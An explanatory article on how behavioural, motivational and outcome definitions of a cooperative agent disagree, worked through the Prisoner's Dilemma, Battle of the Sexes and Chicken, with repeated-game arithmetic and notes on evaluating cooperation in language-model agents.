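# When behaviour, motive and outcome disagree about whether an agent is cooperative: worked cases

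## Scoring an agent under the three definitions

Cooperation roughly means acting together for mutual benefit. Biologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study it, and they all use game theory, the mathematics of situations where each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. The participants, or agents, may be people, animals, firms, governments or computer programs. Cooperative AI, a young research field, studies how programs fare among people and other programs with partly different goals.

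Researchers in all these fields mean at least three different things when they call a single agent cooperative. Under the behavioural definition, an agent is cooperative if it chooses the actions or policies labelled cooperative in the game. Under the motivational definition, it is cooperative if its objective gives positive weight to the payoffs of others. Under the outcome definition, cooperation is present if the players do well together, usually measured by the sum of their payoffs. A generous agent among generous partners in an easy game meets all three definitions. Many agents meet only one or two, and anyone deciding whether to trust or deploy such an agent needs to know which. There is no standard definition, and *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a funder of the field, treats the formal definition of a cooperative agent as an open research question.

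### Three games

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies, which is a number for how good the result is for that player. A strategy is a complete plan of play, often called a policy in longer games. In a game with a single move, it is just the choice of an action. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by switching alone. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions, with fixed probabilities. A one-shot game is played once. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can base their choices on earlier ones.

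In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 (the "reward"), and if both defect, each gets 1 (the "punishment"). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the "temptation") and the cooperator gets 0 (the "sucker" payoff). A player always gets more by defecting, 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. So two selfish players who meet once both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

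In the Battle of the Sexes, two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. If they go to the same concert, the friend who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches the game with the same payoffs and calls it Bach or Stravinsky.

In this version of Chicken, two drivers reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. A driver who goes while the other yields gets 6, and the one who yields gets 2. If both yield, they hesitate and get 3 each. If both go, they crash and get 0 each.

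The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The other two games have several. The friends are in equilibrium when they go to the same concert, and the drivers are in equilibrium when one goes and the other yields. Each of these two games also has a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies, which describes selfish strangers well because they cannot talk and have no convention about who gets the better role. In the Battle of the Sexes, each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Choosing the favourite then earns an expected 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and choosing the other concert earns 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so neither choice is better. They meet with probability 4/9 and share 3 when they do, for an expected total of 4/3. In Chicken, each driver yields with probability 2/5. Yielding then earns an expected 2/5 × 3 + 3/5 × 2 = 2.4 and going earns 2/5 × 6 = 2.4, for a total of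 4.8 between the two drivers. They crash 36% of the time.

### Three formulas

The behavioural score is a frequency:

frequency of cooperation = rounds in which the agent took a cooperative action ÷ rounds played

The arithmetic is trivial, and all the difficulty sits in the label "cooperative".

The motivational definition concerns the agent's objective, the quantity that its choices serve to increase:

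objective = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff

Here α is the altruism weight, the share of the agent's objective given to the other player's payoff. A selfish agent has α = 0. A full altruist has α = 1/2, so it weighs both payoffs equally and maximises their sum. A selfless agent has α = 1 and cares only about the other player's payoff.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a University College London thesis, uses the same idea on a different scale. Its agents maximise their own payoff plus *a* times the other agent's payoff, where *a* is between 0 and 1, and the thesis treats *a* as the agent's degree of cooperation. Dividing this sum by 1 + *a* gives the formula above, with α = *a*/(1 + *a*). Baumann's full cooperator, at *a* = 1, is therefore the full altruist at α = 1/2, and *a* = 1/2 corresponds to α = 1/3. The scale doesn't cover agents that care more about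 their partner than about themselves.

A positive weight α can be too small to change what an agent does. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner who cooperates, the agent values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − α), so it cooperates only if α is at least 2/5. Against a partner who defects, it values cooperating at 5α and defecting at 1, so the threshold is 1/5. An agent with α = 0.1 therefore counts as cooperative by motive but defects against both partners. A score under the motivational definition should include the size of the weight as well as a yes or no. Nobody observes that weight directly. Baumann proposes to estimate a partner's weight by starting from a prior guess and updating it after each action, but concedes that it is in general very hard to work out how likely an agent with a given weight is to act in a given way.

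The outcome definition becomes a joint-welfare score:

joint-welfare score = (achieved sum − baseline sum) ÷ (highest possible sum − baseline sum)

The baseline is what selfish players earn in the symmetric equilibrium of the one-shot game: 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 4/3 in the Battle of the Sexes and 4.8 in Chicken. A score of 0 means the players did as well as selfish strangers would on average, and a score of 1 means they earned as much as they could have together. The score is negative if they earned less than the baseline.

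| Game | What happens | Payoffs | Sum | Joint-welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 |
| | one cooperates, one defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| | both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | same concert | 2, 1 or 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | different concerts | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Chicken | one goes, one yields | 6, 2 | 8 | 1 |
| | both yield | 3, 3 | 6 | 0.375 |
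| | crash | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Baumann uses all three definitions in one thesis. He states the goal of cooperative AI in terms of outcome, as high joint welfare in interactions with other agents, but measures an agent's cooperativeness by motive, as a weight in its objective. He also applies the term to behaviour, labelling one action in each matrix game "cooperation", and reports the probability of mutual cooperation in his experiments separately from the resulting social welfare. Using all three definitions is fine as long as the reader can tell which one a sentence relies on.

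Whatever the baseline, the joint-welfare score adds up different players' payoffs, which makes sense only if a unit means the same to each player. If the payoffs of the friend who likes Bach are doubled, the equilibria and how either friend should play stay the same, but the totals, which were equal, become 5 at Bach and 4 at Stravinsky. The sum also ignores how the players divide it, which is why some researchers prefer welfare measures that respond to distribution. Because the sum describes the group, crediting one agent with the result also requires comparing it with what would have happened had that agent acted otherwise.

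*Altruistic regret* is an outcome measure that leaves out the agent's own payoff. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) defines it as how far the partner's total payoff over the rounds falls short of what the partner would earn in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. In the Battle of the Sexes that benchmark is 1 per round, so each missed meeting adds 1 to the regret. The measure can still be easy to satisfy. In Chicken the benchmark is 2 per round, which is what a partner who always yields earns when the agent always goes, so that agent has no altruistic regret.

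### Which actions count as cooperative

Earlier multi-agent research applied the label "cooperative" to single actions. Researchers drew a two-by-two table, called one action "cooperate" and counted how often each agent chose it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected that real decisions to cooperate stretch over time, and they applied the label to policies instead. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that takes the rival out of play for a while. No single step in such a game is cooperative or uncooperative, so the researchers measured how often each policy fired the beam while both agents were in play. They treated low use as cooperation and high use as defection. Because the measure is continuous, they had to choose cut-offs, and a policy that falls between them gets no label.

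Applying the label "cooperative" to policies still leaves open what makes a policy cooperative. The behavioural definition has two readings in the literature, and most authors do not distinguish them.

Under one definition, which may be called the joint-optimum reading, an action is cooperative if it belongs to some joint policy that maximises the sum of payoffs. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) define this formally in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the two agents' combined rewards over time, with later rewards discounted, and a single policy cooperative if some partner policy would complete such a pair. *Translucent Players* (2014) uses a similar idea, that people who cooperate in a social dilemma play their part in the combination of actions with the highest total welfare.

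The giving-way reading, on which an action is cooperative if it gives way to the partner at a cost to oneself, is closer to everyday speech. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* defines cooperation as a costly action that benefits another individual by more than it costs. *Banking on cooperation* takes a looser definition from evolutionary biology, on which the act must benefit its recipient but need not cost the actor anything, though it often does.

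In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two readings pick out the same action. The highest total, 6, requires both players to cooperate, so the best joint plan never includes defection. Cooperating is also a concession, because the player gives up 2 points against a cooperator or 1 against a defector, and the partner gains 3 or 4 respectively. Most of the field developed around this game, which may explain why so few authors saw a need to choose between the readings.

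The joint-optimum and giving-way readings score agents differently in the Battle of the Sexes. Meeting at either concert gives the highest total, so heading for either one is part of some best joint plan. On the joint-optimum reading, every agent therefore always cooperates, even one that always insists on its own favourite. On the giving-way reading, only heading for the partner's favourite counts as cooperation. Even that fits awkwardly, because the concession helps the partner only if the partner also goes to that concert. If both concede, they miss each other and both lose. The "cost" here has to mean giving up one's best result, 2, in favour of the partner's.

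In Chicken the highest total, 8, needs one driver to go and the other to yield, so both actions count as cooperative under the joint-optimum reading. Only yielding counts under the giving-way reading. Under the strict rule that the benefit to the other driver must exceed a positive cost to oneself, nobody in this game ever cooperates. Yielding to a driver who also yields lowers one's own payoff by 3 and raises the other's by only 1, and yielding to a driver who goes has no cost, since the alternative is a crash. Under the looser biological definition, yielding is cooperative because it always leaves the other driver better off.

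This result depends on the payoffs. In the standard version of Chicken that Leibo and colleagues give, a driver who goes alone gets 4, one who yields alone gets 1, and two who yield get 3 each. Two yielders earn 6 together and a mixed pair earns 5, so yielding is the only action that passes either reading. Leibo and colleagues require that in every social dilemma, twice the reward for mutual cooperation must exceed the temptation and sucker payoffs combined. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) sets the same condition for Chicken. Payoffs of 6, 3, 2 and 0 fail it, since 2 × 3 is less than 6 + 2. *Translucent Players* excludes such cases with a different condition, admitting only games with a single equilibrium and a single combination of actions that gives the highest welfare.

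Not every formal test excludes them. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), building on work by Peña and Nöldeke, requires that mutual cooperation beat mutual defection and that a player's cooperation benefit the partner. Yielding meets both conditions in the present Chicken. Each driver gets 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does, and a driver who yields gets 3 if the other also yields and 2 if the other does not. Yielding therefore counts as cooperative under this test, even though two drivers who both yield get a quarter less than the available total. In the Battle of the Sexes neither action passes, because the two friends get 0 whether they both give way or both insist.

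A frequency of cooperation is therefore uninformative unless we know which reading was used to label the behaviour. The joint-optimum reading is too lenient where several joint plans are equally good, because an agent meets it whenever a suitable partner could exist. The giving-way reading distinguishes better between agents in those games, but it counts every concession in the agent's favour, even wasted ones.

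Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, built a scale that can register wasted concessions. They define cooperativeness as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes, distinguish it from altruism and competitiveness, and score it from −3 to +3. At −3, an agent refuses to collaborate even to avoid its own destruction. At +3, it over-cooperates to an extreme. A competent agent scores 0. It collaborates when that raises the expected value of the result and declines otherwise. In one example, two agents do best by taking 50 files each, so an agent that risks a crash by taking 90 to cover for its partner has chosen wrongly. So far they have checked only the consistency of the test items. A second language model, given the rubric, recovered the intended range exactly for 62% of the cooperativeness items and to within one level for 97%. This check did not measure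 the cooperativeness of any AI system.

The 2024 Concordia contest, in which 25 teams entered agents built on a language model, shows how a behavioural rule can change in practice. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal rule. Under this rule, the designers sort the strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones in advance, then score an agent by the share of the whole population that plays jointly cooperative strategies. That population contains copies of the agent and background players written by the designers, so the score depends partly on how the background players behave. The rule is attractive because it avoids comparing one player's welfare with another's.

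The organisers computed each agent's individual return. A language model assigned scores to the outcomes, and the organisers rescaled them so that 0 was the lowest result theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 the highest. They then ranked the agents by Elo, the chess rating system. The average agent scored 0.426. Individual return is not the frequency of cooperative acts, the weight in an objective or a joint total. Smith and colleagues defend using it because they built scenarios in which an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself. That defence is reasonable as far as the design holds, but they also report that the test scenarios offered several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. An agent that took those opportunities could raise its return without cooperating with anybody.

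### One pair scored in full

Take two unconditional cooperators, agents that cooperate in every round whatever the partner does, and let them play the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds.

Each agent cooperates in all ten rounds, so its cooperation frequency is 1 on either reading of the label. Each earns 30, so the pair earns 60. The baseline over ten rounds is 20 and the maximum is 60, so the joint-welfare score is (60 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 1.

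Determining the motive requires information from outside the record of play. Suppose both agents are full altruists. Each then values a round of mutual cooperation at ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3 and a round of defecting against its partner at ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, so cooperating serves its objective and the verdict is yes under all three definitions. But any weight above 2/5 on the partner's payoff would produce the same ten rounds. A default, meaning a habit of play that stays nearly the same when the incentives or partners change, could also produce them in a program designed without regard to anyone's payoff. The record does rule out a selfish agent that knew its partner would cooperate regardless and chose accordingly, because that agent would defect and collect 5 a round.

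If an unconditional defector replaces one of the two cooperators, the remaining cooperator still has a frequency of 1 and the same altruism weight, because both measures describe the agent and carry over from partner to partner. The cooperator earns nothing in ten rounds while its partner earns 50, which gives a joint-welfare score of (50 − 20) ÷ 40 = 0.75. This score describes the pair, and it stays fairly high even though one member earns nothing.

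Games this small illustrate the definitions, but they are poor evidence of how an agent will behave elsewhere. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli points out that current language models react strongly to how an experimenter words a game, have probably seen the classic games in training, and may cooperate because they lack strategic skill. Tilli proposes assessing properties such as altruism, trustworthiness and exploitability one at a time, which fits the arithmetic above because an agent can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

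The definitions disagree in a few regular ways. Selfish agents can cooperate round after round if they expect to meet again and are patient enough, as the folk theorem allows. Two kind friends can each go to the other's favourite concert and miss each other, which gives a joint-welfare score of −0.8. In Chicken, a driver who always goes can count on a timid partner to yield, or can happen to meet one who does. In both cases the payoffs are 6 and 2 and the joint-welfare score is 1. The "no" for that driver's behaviour in the table assumes the giving-way reading. On the joint-optimum reading, going would count as cooperative too.

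| Agents | Behavioural definition | Motivational definition | Outcome definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents that cooperate in a repeated game | yes | no | yes |
| Altruists that miscoordinate | yes | yes | no |
| Exploiters and the merely lucky | no | no | yes |

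## Judging selfish agents that cooperate in a repeated game

Two selfish agents can cooperate in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if each expects the other to retaliate against defection, and the later losses would outweigh the immediate gain. How much those losses matter depends on the discount factor δ, which is either the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one or the chance that there is a next round. At δ = 0.9, one point in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points now. If δ is the chance of another round, the game lasts ten rounds on average.

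### How much patience cooperation takes

A player who uses grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. Suppose both agents use it and one of them considers defecting. That agent would get the temptation payoff T once and the punishment P in every later round. If it cooperates, it gets the reward R every time. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

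which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 5 + 9 = 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 3/0.6 = 5 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6 = 5.67, so a selfish agent defects at once.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The political scientist Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, reports two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both of which tit-for-tat won. But forgiveness makes cheating cheaper. A player can defect, cooperate for one round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then start again with a clean slate. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation is at least as good only if R + δR ≥ T + δS, where S is the sucker payoff, and therefore only if

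δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3

Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move, so the best way to cheat it is either this alternation or constant defection, and Axelrod derives 2/3 as the threshold for δ with these payoffs. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5, constant defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8, so a selfish agent cooperates with a grim trigger player but alternates against a tit-for-tat player.

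The two strategies also differ in whether a selfish player would carry out the threat. Grim trigger punishes with mutual defection, which is the equilibrium of the one-shot game, so neither player gains by abandoning the punishment. Two grim trigger players are therefore in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that their strategies are best responses after every possible history of play, including histories they never expect to see. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that two tit-for-tat players are not. After one stray defection they would take turns retaliating forever, and with the present payoffs and any δ above 2/3, the player whose turn it is to retaliate would do better to cooperate.

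### What the folk theorem guarantees

Grim trigger is one instance of a general result, the folk theorem, which is stated in terms of minimax payoffs and feasible payoffs. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player whose partner always defects gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes gives the players those payoffs on average.

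The simpler version goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). It covers any feasible payoffs that give every player more than a particular Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game would. If the players are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs. The players follow an agreed pattern until someone departs from it, and then play the one-shot equilibrium from then on.

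Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger version. For any feasible pair of payoffs in a two-player game that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, if δ is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly that pair on average. The proof assumes that the players can coordinate using a public random signal. Without one, they can reach some of these pairs only approximately.

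In this proof, after a deviation both players hold each other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed pattern. A deviation during the punishment restarts the count. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, because a player who cheats gains 2 and then loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition, because the group must be able to punish one member and later reward those who did the punishing, which is impossible if everyone's payoffs always rise and fall together.

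In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff and the one-shot equilibrium payoff are both 1, so the two versions of the theorem cover the same outcomes. Mutual cooperation is one of these outcomes, but the theorem doesn't show that it is more likely than any other. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium for every δ, because cooperating with someone who is certain to defect only lowers a player's score.

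Lopsided arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the first defects and the second cooperates. If either deviates from this pattern, both defect for ever. At δ = 0.9 the first player gets about 39.5 and the second about 15.8. The second player would get at most 14 by deviating, so it keeps to the pattern. The joint-welfare score is 0.88, which does not show that the first player gets two and a half times as much as the second. Lerer and Peysakhovich mention a stranger equilibrium, in which the players cooperate only in rounds whose numbers factor into small primes.

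Knowing that two agents are selfish and patient is not enough to predict what they will do. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of programs that learn by trial and error on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent could base its move on the previous round. Tit-for-tat and a version of grim trigger were both available, and training started from mutual cooperation, the most favourable point. None of the pairs learned to cooperate. The researchers explain that a conditional strategy does well only if the partner also adopts one, while defection is simple and does well against almost anyone.

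Axelrod gives a more hopeful account of how cooperation starts, which depends on who plays whom. At δ = 0.9, constant defectors earn 10 from each other. A tit-for-tat player earns only 9 against a defector, because it loses one point in the first round, so a single tit-for-tat newcomer does worse than the defectors around it. But tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other. A group of them therefore outscores the defectors once the share *p* of their games that they play with each other satisfies 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10, which takes just under 5% of their games.

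### The verdicts on the pair

Two selfish agents that have settled on grim trigger at δ = 0.9 cooperate in every round, so their frequency of cooperation is 1. Each values only its own payoff, so neither is cooperative by motive. Together they earn the maximum, so their joint-welfare score is 1. That score doesn't count effects on anyone outside the game, such as the customers of two firms that keep their prices high together.

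The agents' moves reveal their motives no better here than in the case of the unconditional cooperators. Grim trigger relies on a threat, and as long as the threat is effective neither agent carries it out, so it doesn't appear in the record of moves. An observer can only tell this pair from two full altruists by learning what the agents would do under other conditions.

### Four changes to the game

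By comparison, cooperation is the dominant action for full altruists (α = 1/2), meaning that it is better whatever the partner does. Two full altruists therefore cooperate even when there are no future rounds.

Cooperation becomes dominant once the agent's altruism, α, exceeds 2/5, because the thresholds from the one-shot game were 2/5 against a cooperator and 1/5 against a defector. Between 1/5 and 2/5, the agent prefers to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of Chicken. Below 1/5, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a little altruism still reduces the patience required to sustain cooperation. At α = 0.1, the grim trigger threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.43.

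The table shows joint-welfare scores when one condition changes and the others stay the same. Each agent has a partner with the same objective, except in the last row.

| Condition | Selfish agent | Full altruist |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, no known end, grim trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Both players know which round is the last | 0 | 1 |
| δ = 0.4 | 0, or 0.75 if they take turns | 1 |
| Players misread 1% of moves, over a very long game | 0 with grim trigger, 0.625 with tit-for-tat | 1 |
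| The partner cooperates whatever happens | 0.75 | 1 |

**A known last round.** If two selfish players know which round is last, both defect in it because neither can be punished later. Both can foresee this, so they know their choices in the second-to-last round won't affect the last one, and they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. In a ten-round game, each earns 10 instead of the 30 they would get by always cooperating.

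The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish and reasons in the same way, that the other is certain of this too, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a little doubt can change the result. Suppose each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the partner is a "crazy" type who plays grim trigger no matter how near the end is. A selfish player who defects with *n* rounds left gets at most 5 + (*n* − 1). One who cooperates until the partner defects gets 3*n* against the crazy type and, at worst, *n* − 1 against a selfish one. Cooperating is therefore better whenever 0.01 × (2*n* + 1) > 5, which is true when at least 250 rounds remain. So a game of 1,000 rounds has an equilibrium in which both selfish players cooperate for at least the first 750. But the modeller chooses what kind of craziness the players fear, and other kinds support other outcomes, so this result,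 like the folk theorem, does not pick out a single outcome.

At a lower δ of 0.4, grim trigger no longer deters defection. Two selfish agents may then defect forever, but they do better by taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates and the roles switching each round. The player whose turn it is to lose gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, and accepts this as long as 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/4. Together they earn 5 points per round, rather than the 6 they would earn from mutual cooperation, and each agent cooperates half the time.

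Axelrod gives several examples of cooperation weakening when people expect fewer future dealings with each other. When a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers start refusing to pay, claiming that the goods were faulty or late. A member of Congress who looks likely to lose the next election may find it harder to do business with colleagues on trust. The customers and colleagues need not have become more selfish.

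Suppose each player misreads the other's move 1% of the time, and the payoffs arrive too late to correct the mistake. Under grim trigger, a single misreading ends cooperation permanently, and the chance that two players get through 50 rounds without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Between two tit-for-tat players, a misreading starts a series of alternating retaliations, which continues until another misreading happens to either restore cooperation or cause mutual defection. Over a very long game, the four possible outcomes occur equally often, so each player averages 2.25 per round.

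When Axelrod reran his first tournament with 1% of moves misread, players defected a good deal more, but tit-for-tat still came first. Many of its rivals were less forgiving and so recovered from mutual retaliation less often. He suggests answering a defection with only nine-tenths as much retaliation, so that cycles of retaliation die out. The drop in cooperation here is little evidence about motive, because both players wanted the arrangement to continue and were willing to do their part.

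If the partner cannot punish defection, perhaps because it can't observe the agent's moves or has no way to respond to them, it cooperates whatever happens. An agent that mechanically follows grim trigger would cooperate with this partner for ever, and so would the full altruist. A selfish agent that understands the situation would cooperate if the partner could retaliate, but here it defects in every round and the partner gets nothing.

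In quiet sectors of the First World War trenches, opposing infantry units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill, as long as the other side did too. The artillery sat further back, where retaliation was less likely to reach it, so it had less reason to keep the peace. Axelrod recounts that the infantry tried to win over the artillery's forward observers and gave them whatever delicacies they could spare.

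### Cooperation or compliance

People disagree about whether the grim trigger pair's conduct counts as cooperation. Axelrod clearly thinks it does. He writes that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship", and he thinks this kind of cooperation is sturdier than goodwill because selfish people can benefit from others' altruism without returning it, whereas reciprocity makes exploitation unprofitable. Someone who cooperates unconditionally gets hurt and also spoils the partner, who will go on to exploit others in the community.

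Much commerce seems to work the same way. Dealers in diamond markets exchange goods worth millions on a handshake, because they know they will deal with each other again. Axelrod also cites a large manufacturer of packaging materials that checked its records and found it had no legally binding contract for two-thirds of its customers' orders.

Economists who study institutions also tend to ask which rules make good conduct worthwhile for self-interested people. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents and call it "morality-agnostic". They study four arrangements that let selfish agents cooperate: repeated play, reputation, mediators that choose on the players' behalf, and contracts in which players pay each other for costly actions. They object that training or prompting agents to be kind works only if users and developers choose to do it, and that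 competition may undo it. In their simulations, selection for individual payoff increased cooperation once one of these arrangements was in place.

The motivational definition leads to the opposing view that an agent whose objective gives no weight to its partner is complying with a system of rewards and penalties, and will stop complying when that system ends. Baumann's degree of cooperation, which is the weight on the other agent's payoff, would be zero for both agents in the grim trigger pair, however long they went on cooperating.

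Three of the four changes favour the compliance view. When the end is known, when δ falls, or when the partner cannot punish, the agent's objective stays the same and its conduct gets worse. Defenders of incentives have good answers to the first two, because people can often make the future matter again. Axelrod notes that a politician about to retire has little to fear from voters but that a political party still has to worry about them, so parties have a reason to choose candidates who won't abuse their last term. He also recommends more frequent dealings. If a payoff two years away is worth half as much as one today, two firms that trade every two years have δ = 0.5, which is just enough for grim trigger and too little for tit-for-tat. If they trade every month, δ is 0.97.

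The case is harder when a partner cannot punish. Reputation, mediators and contracts can impose penalties from outside, but they protect only the partners they cover. Repetition is a weak substitute when partners keep changing. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation it induced among language models deteriorated drastically under those conditions. An agent that treats others well only when they can retaliate is not cooperative in the sense that matters to those who can't, and here the compliance view seems right.

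Misread moves don't settle whether a selfish agent that cooperates counts as cooperative, because they harm strategies that punish defection, whatever the agent's motive. An unconditional altruist avoids this harm only because it ignores what its partner does, so it would also ignore a real defection.

The case for incentives rests mainly on how an agent fares against a hostile partner, which none of the four changes introduces. Against a constant defector at δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gets 9, one point less than if it had defected throughout. A full altruist that cooperates in every round gets 0. The altruist also cannot deter a selfish partner with grim trigger. By its own objective, cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 per round and mutual defection only 1, so a partner who knows that objective also knows the altruist would not carry out a permanent punishment.

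A short punishment, by contrast, can be worthwhile for an altruist. Two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter a selfish partner at δ = 0.9. By its own objective, the altruist loses 2.85 during those rounds and then gains 4.05 from the return to mutual cooperation, compared with continued exploitation. A patient altruist therefore has reason to reciprocate too. Agents that cooperate unconditionally risk exploitation, but an altruistic objective doesn't require unconditional cooperation.

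Both sides call their kind of cooperation robust, but they mean robust against different threats. Cooperation based on incentives holds up well against bad partners but badly when circumstances change. Cooperation based on a large altruism weight survives such changes but needs reciprocity to protect it against bad partners. The weight has to be large because an agent with α = 0.1 still defects when the last round is known, when δ is 0.4, or when its partner can't punish.

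Axelrod allows his egoists to care about others. He writes that a sister's self-interest may include her brother's welfare, and he assumes only that such concern does not fully settle when to cooperate. With the payoffs used here, the players still face a Prisoner's Dilemma at any α below 1/5, so his theory covers slightly altruistic agents as well as selfish ones.

Axelrod's account of the trenches also suggests that incentives can create concern where there was none. When German shells landed during one quiet spell, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology to the British, saying he hoped nobody was hurt and blaming the Prussian artillery. Axelrod reads this as moral regret that went beyond avoiding retaliation. He argues that long cooperation had made the two sides care about each other's welfare, which in the terms used here means that α had risen above zero. Then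 the commanders ordered raids on the enemy trenches, which the troops could not fake because headquarters could count prisoners and casualties. The truces collapsed once the incentives for them were gone, despite whatever concern had grown up between the two sides, and the men came to see revenge as something they owed their dead comrades.

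## Testing whether cooperation depends on incentives

Two grim trigger players who cooperate in every round leave the same record as two full altruists. To find out why they cooperate, an evaluator has to change something and see whether they stop. The agent may also be following a default, a fixed habit of play. An agent that pays an equal share by default looks cooperative wherever that is the cooperative choice, but it also pays where the payment benefits nobody.

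It makes sense to start by changing the rules of the game, removing either future rounds or the benefit of cooperating, because this requires no access to the agent. Fixing the partner's behaviour requires control of the other players, and restating the agent's goal requires control of its instructions.

### Remove the future

In a round that the players know is the last, a selfish agent defects. A full altruist still cooperates, and so does an agent with a cooperative default, out of habit. Steady cooperation in the last round is therefore evidence against selfishness, but it can't distinguish altruism from a default.

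Cooperation can drop in the last round even when players aren't selfish. Some people are glad to cooperate with a cooperator but defect at the end because they expect their partner to. If both players move at the same time, these people's choices look the same as selfish ones.

In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2012) paired up 180 people at Tilburg University for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player responded to the other's move. Each round had a 60% chance of being followed by another. In the main version, with 30 pairs, nobody knew whether the current round was the last, so the players chose a move for each possibility. The second mover chose four moves, since they also had to decide how to respond to cooperation and to defection in each case. A second mover who defects in the last round against a first mover who has cooperated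 can't be doing it for fear of being let down.

Second movers chose defection in all four cases 44% of the time. In another 33% of choices, they returned cooperation only if the game would continue, which Reuben and Suetens call reputation building. In 6%, they returned cooperation even in the last round and answered defection with defection. They cooperated in all four cases less than 5% of the time. Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative moves. Two control versions, in which players knew before choosing whether the round was the last, produced similar rates of cooperation, so asking for all the moves in advance doesn't seem to have distorted the result.

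The payoffs make altruism hard to detect, though. Mutual cooperation paid 22 each, mutual defection paid 15 each, and a lone defector got 33 while the partner got 10. In the last round, a second mover facing a cooperator could therefore produce a combined payoff of 44 by cooperating or 43 by defecting. Even someone who valued both players' payoffs equally would only just prefer to cooperate, and anyone who gave the partner's payoff less than 11/23 (about 0.48) of the total weight would defect. Some of the reputation builders may have cared a good deal about their partners, but not enough to cooperate when no rounds remained.

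No fixed altruism weight (α) explains the 6% who reciprocated to the end. With these payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator requires an α of at least 0.48, while defecting on a defector requires an α of at most 5/23, about 0.22. These people apparently cared more about a partner who had treated them well.

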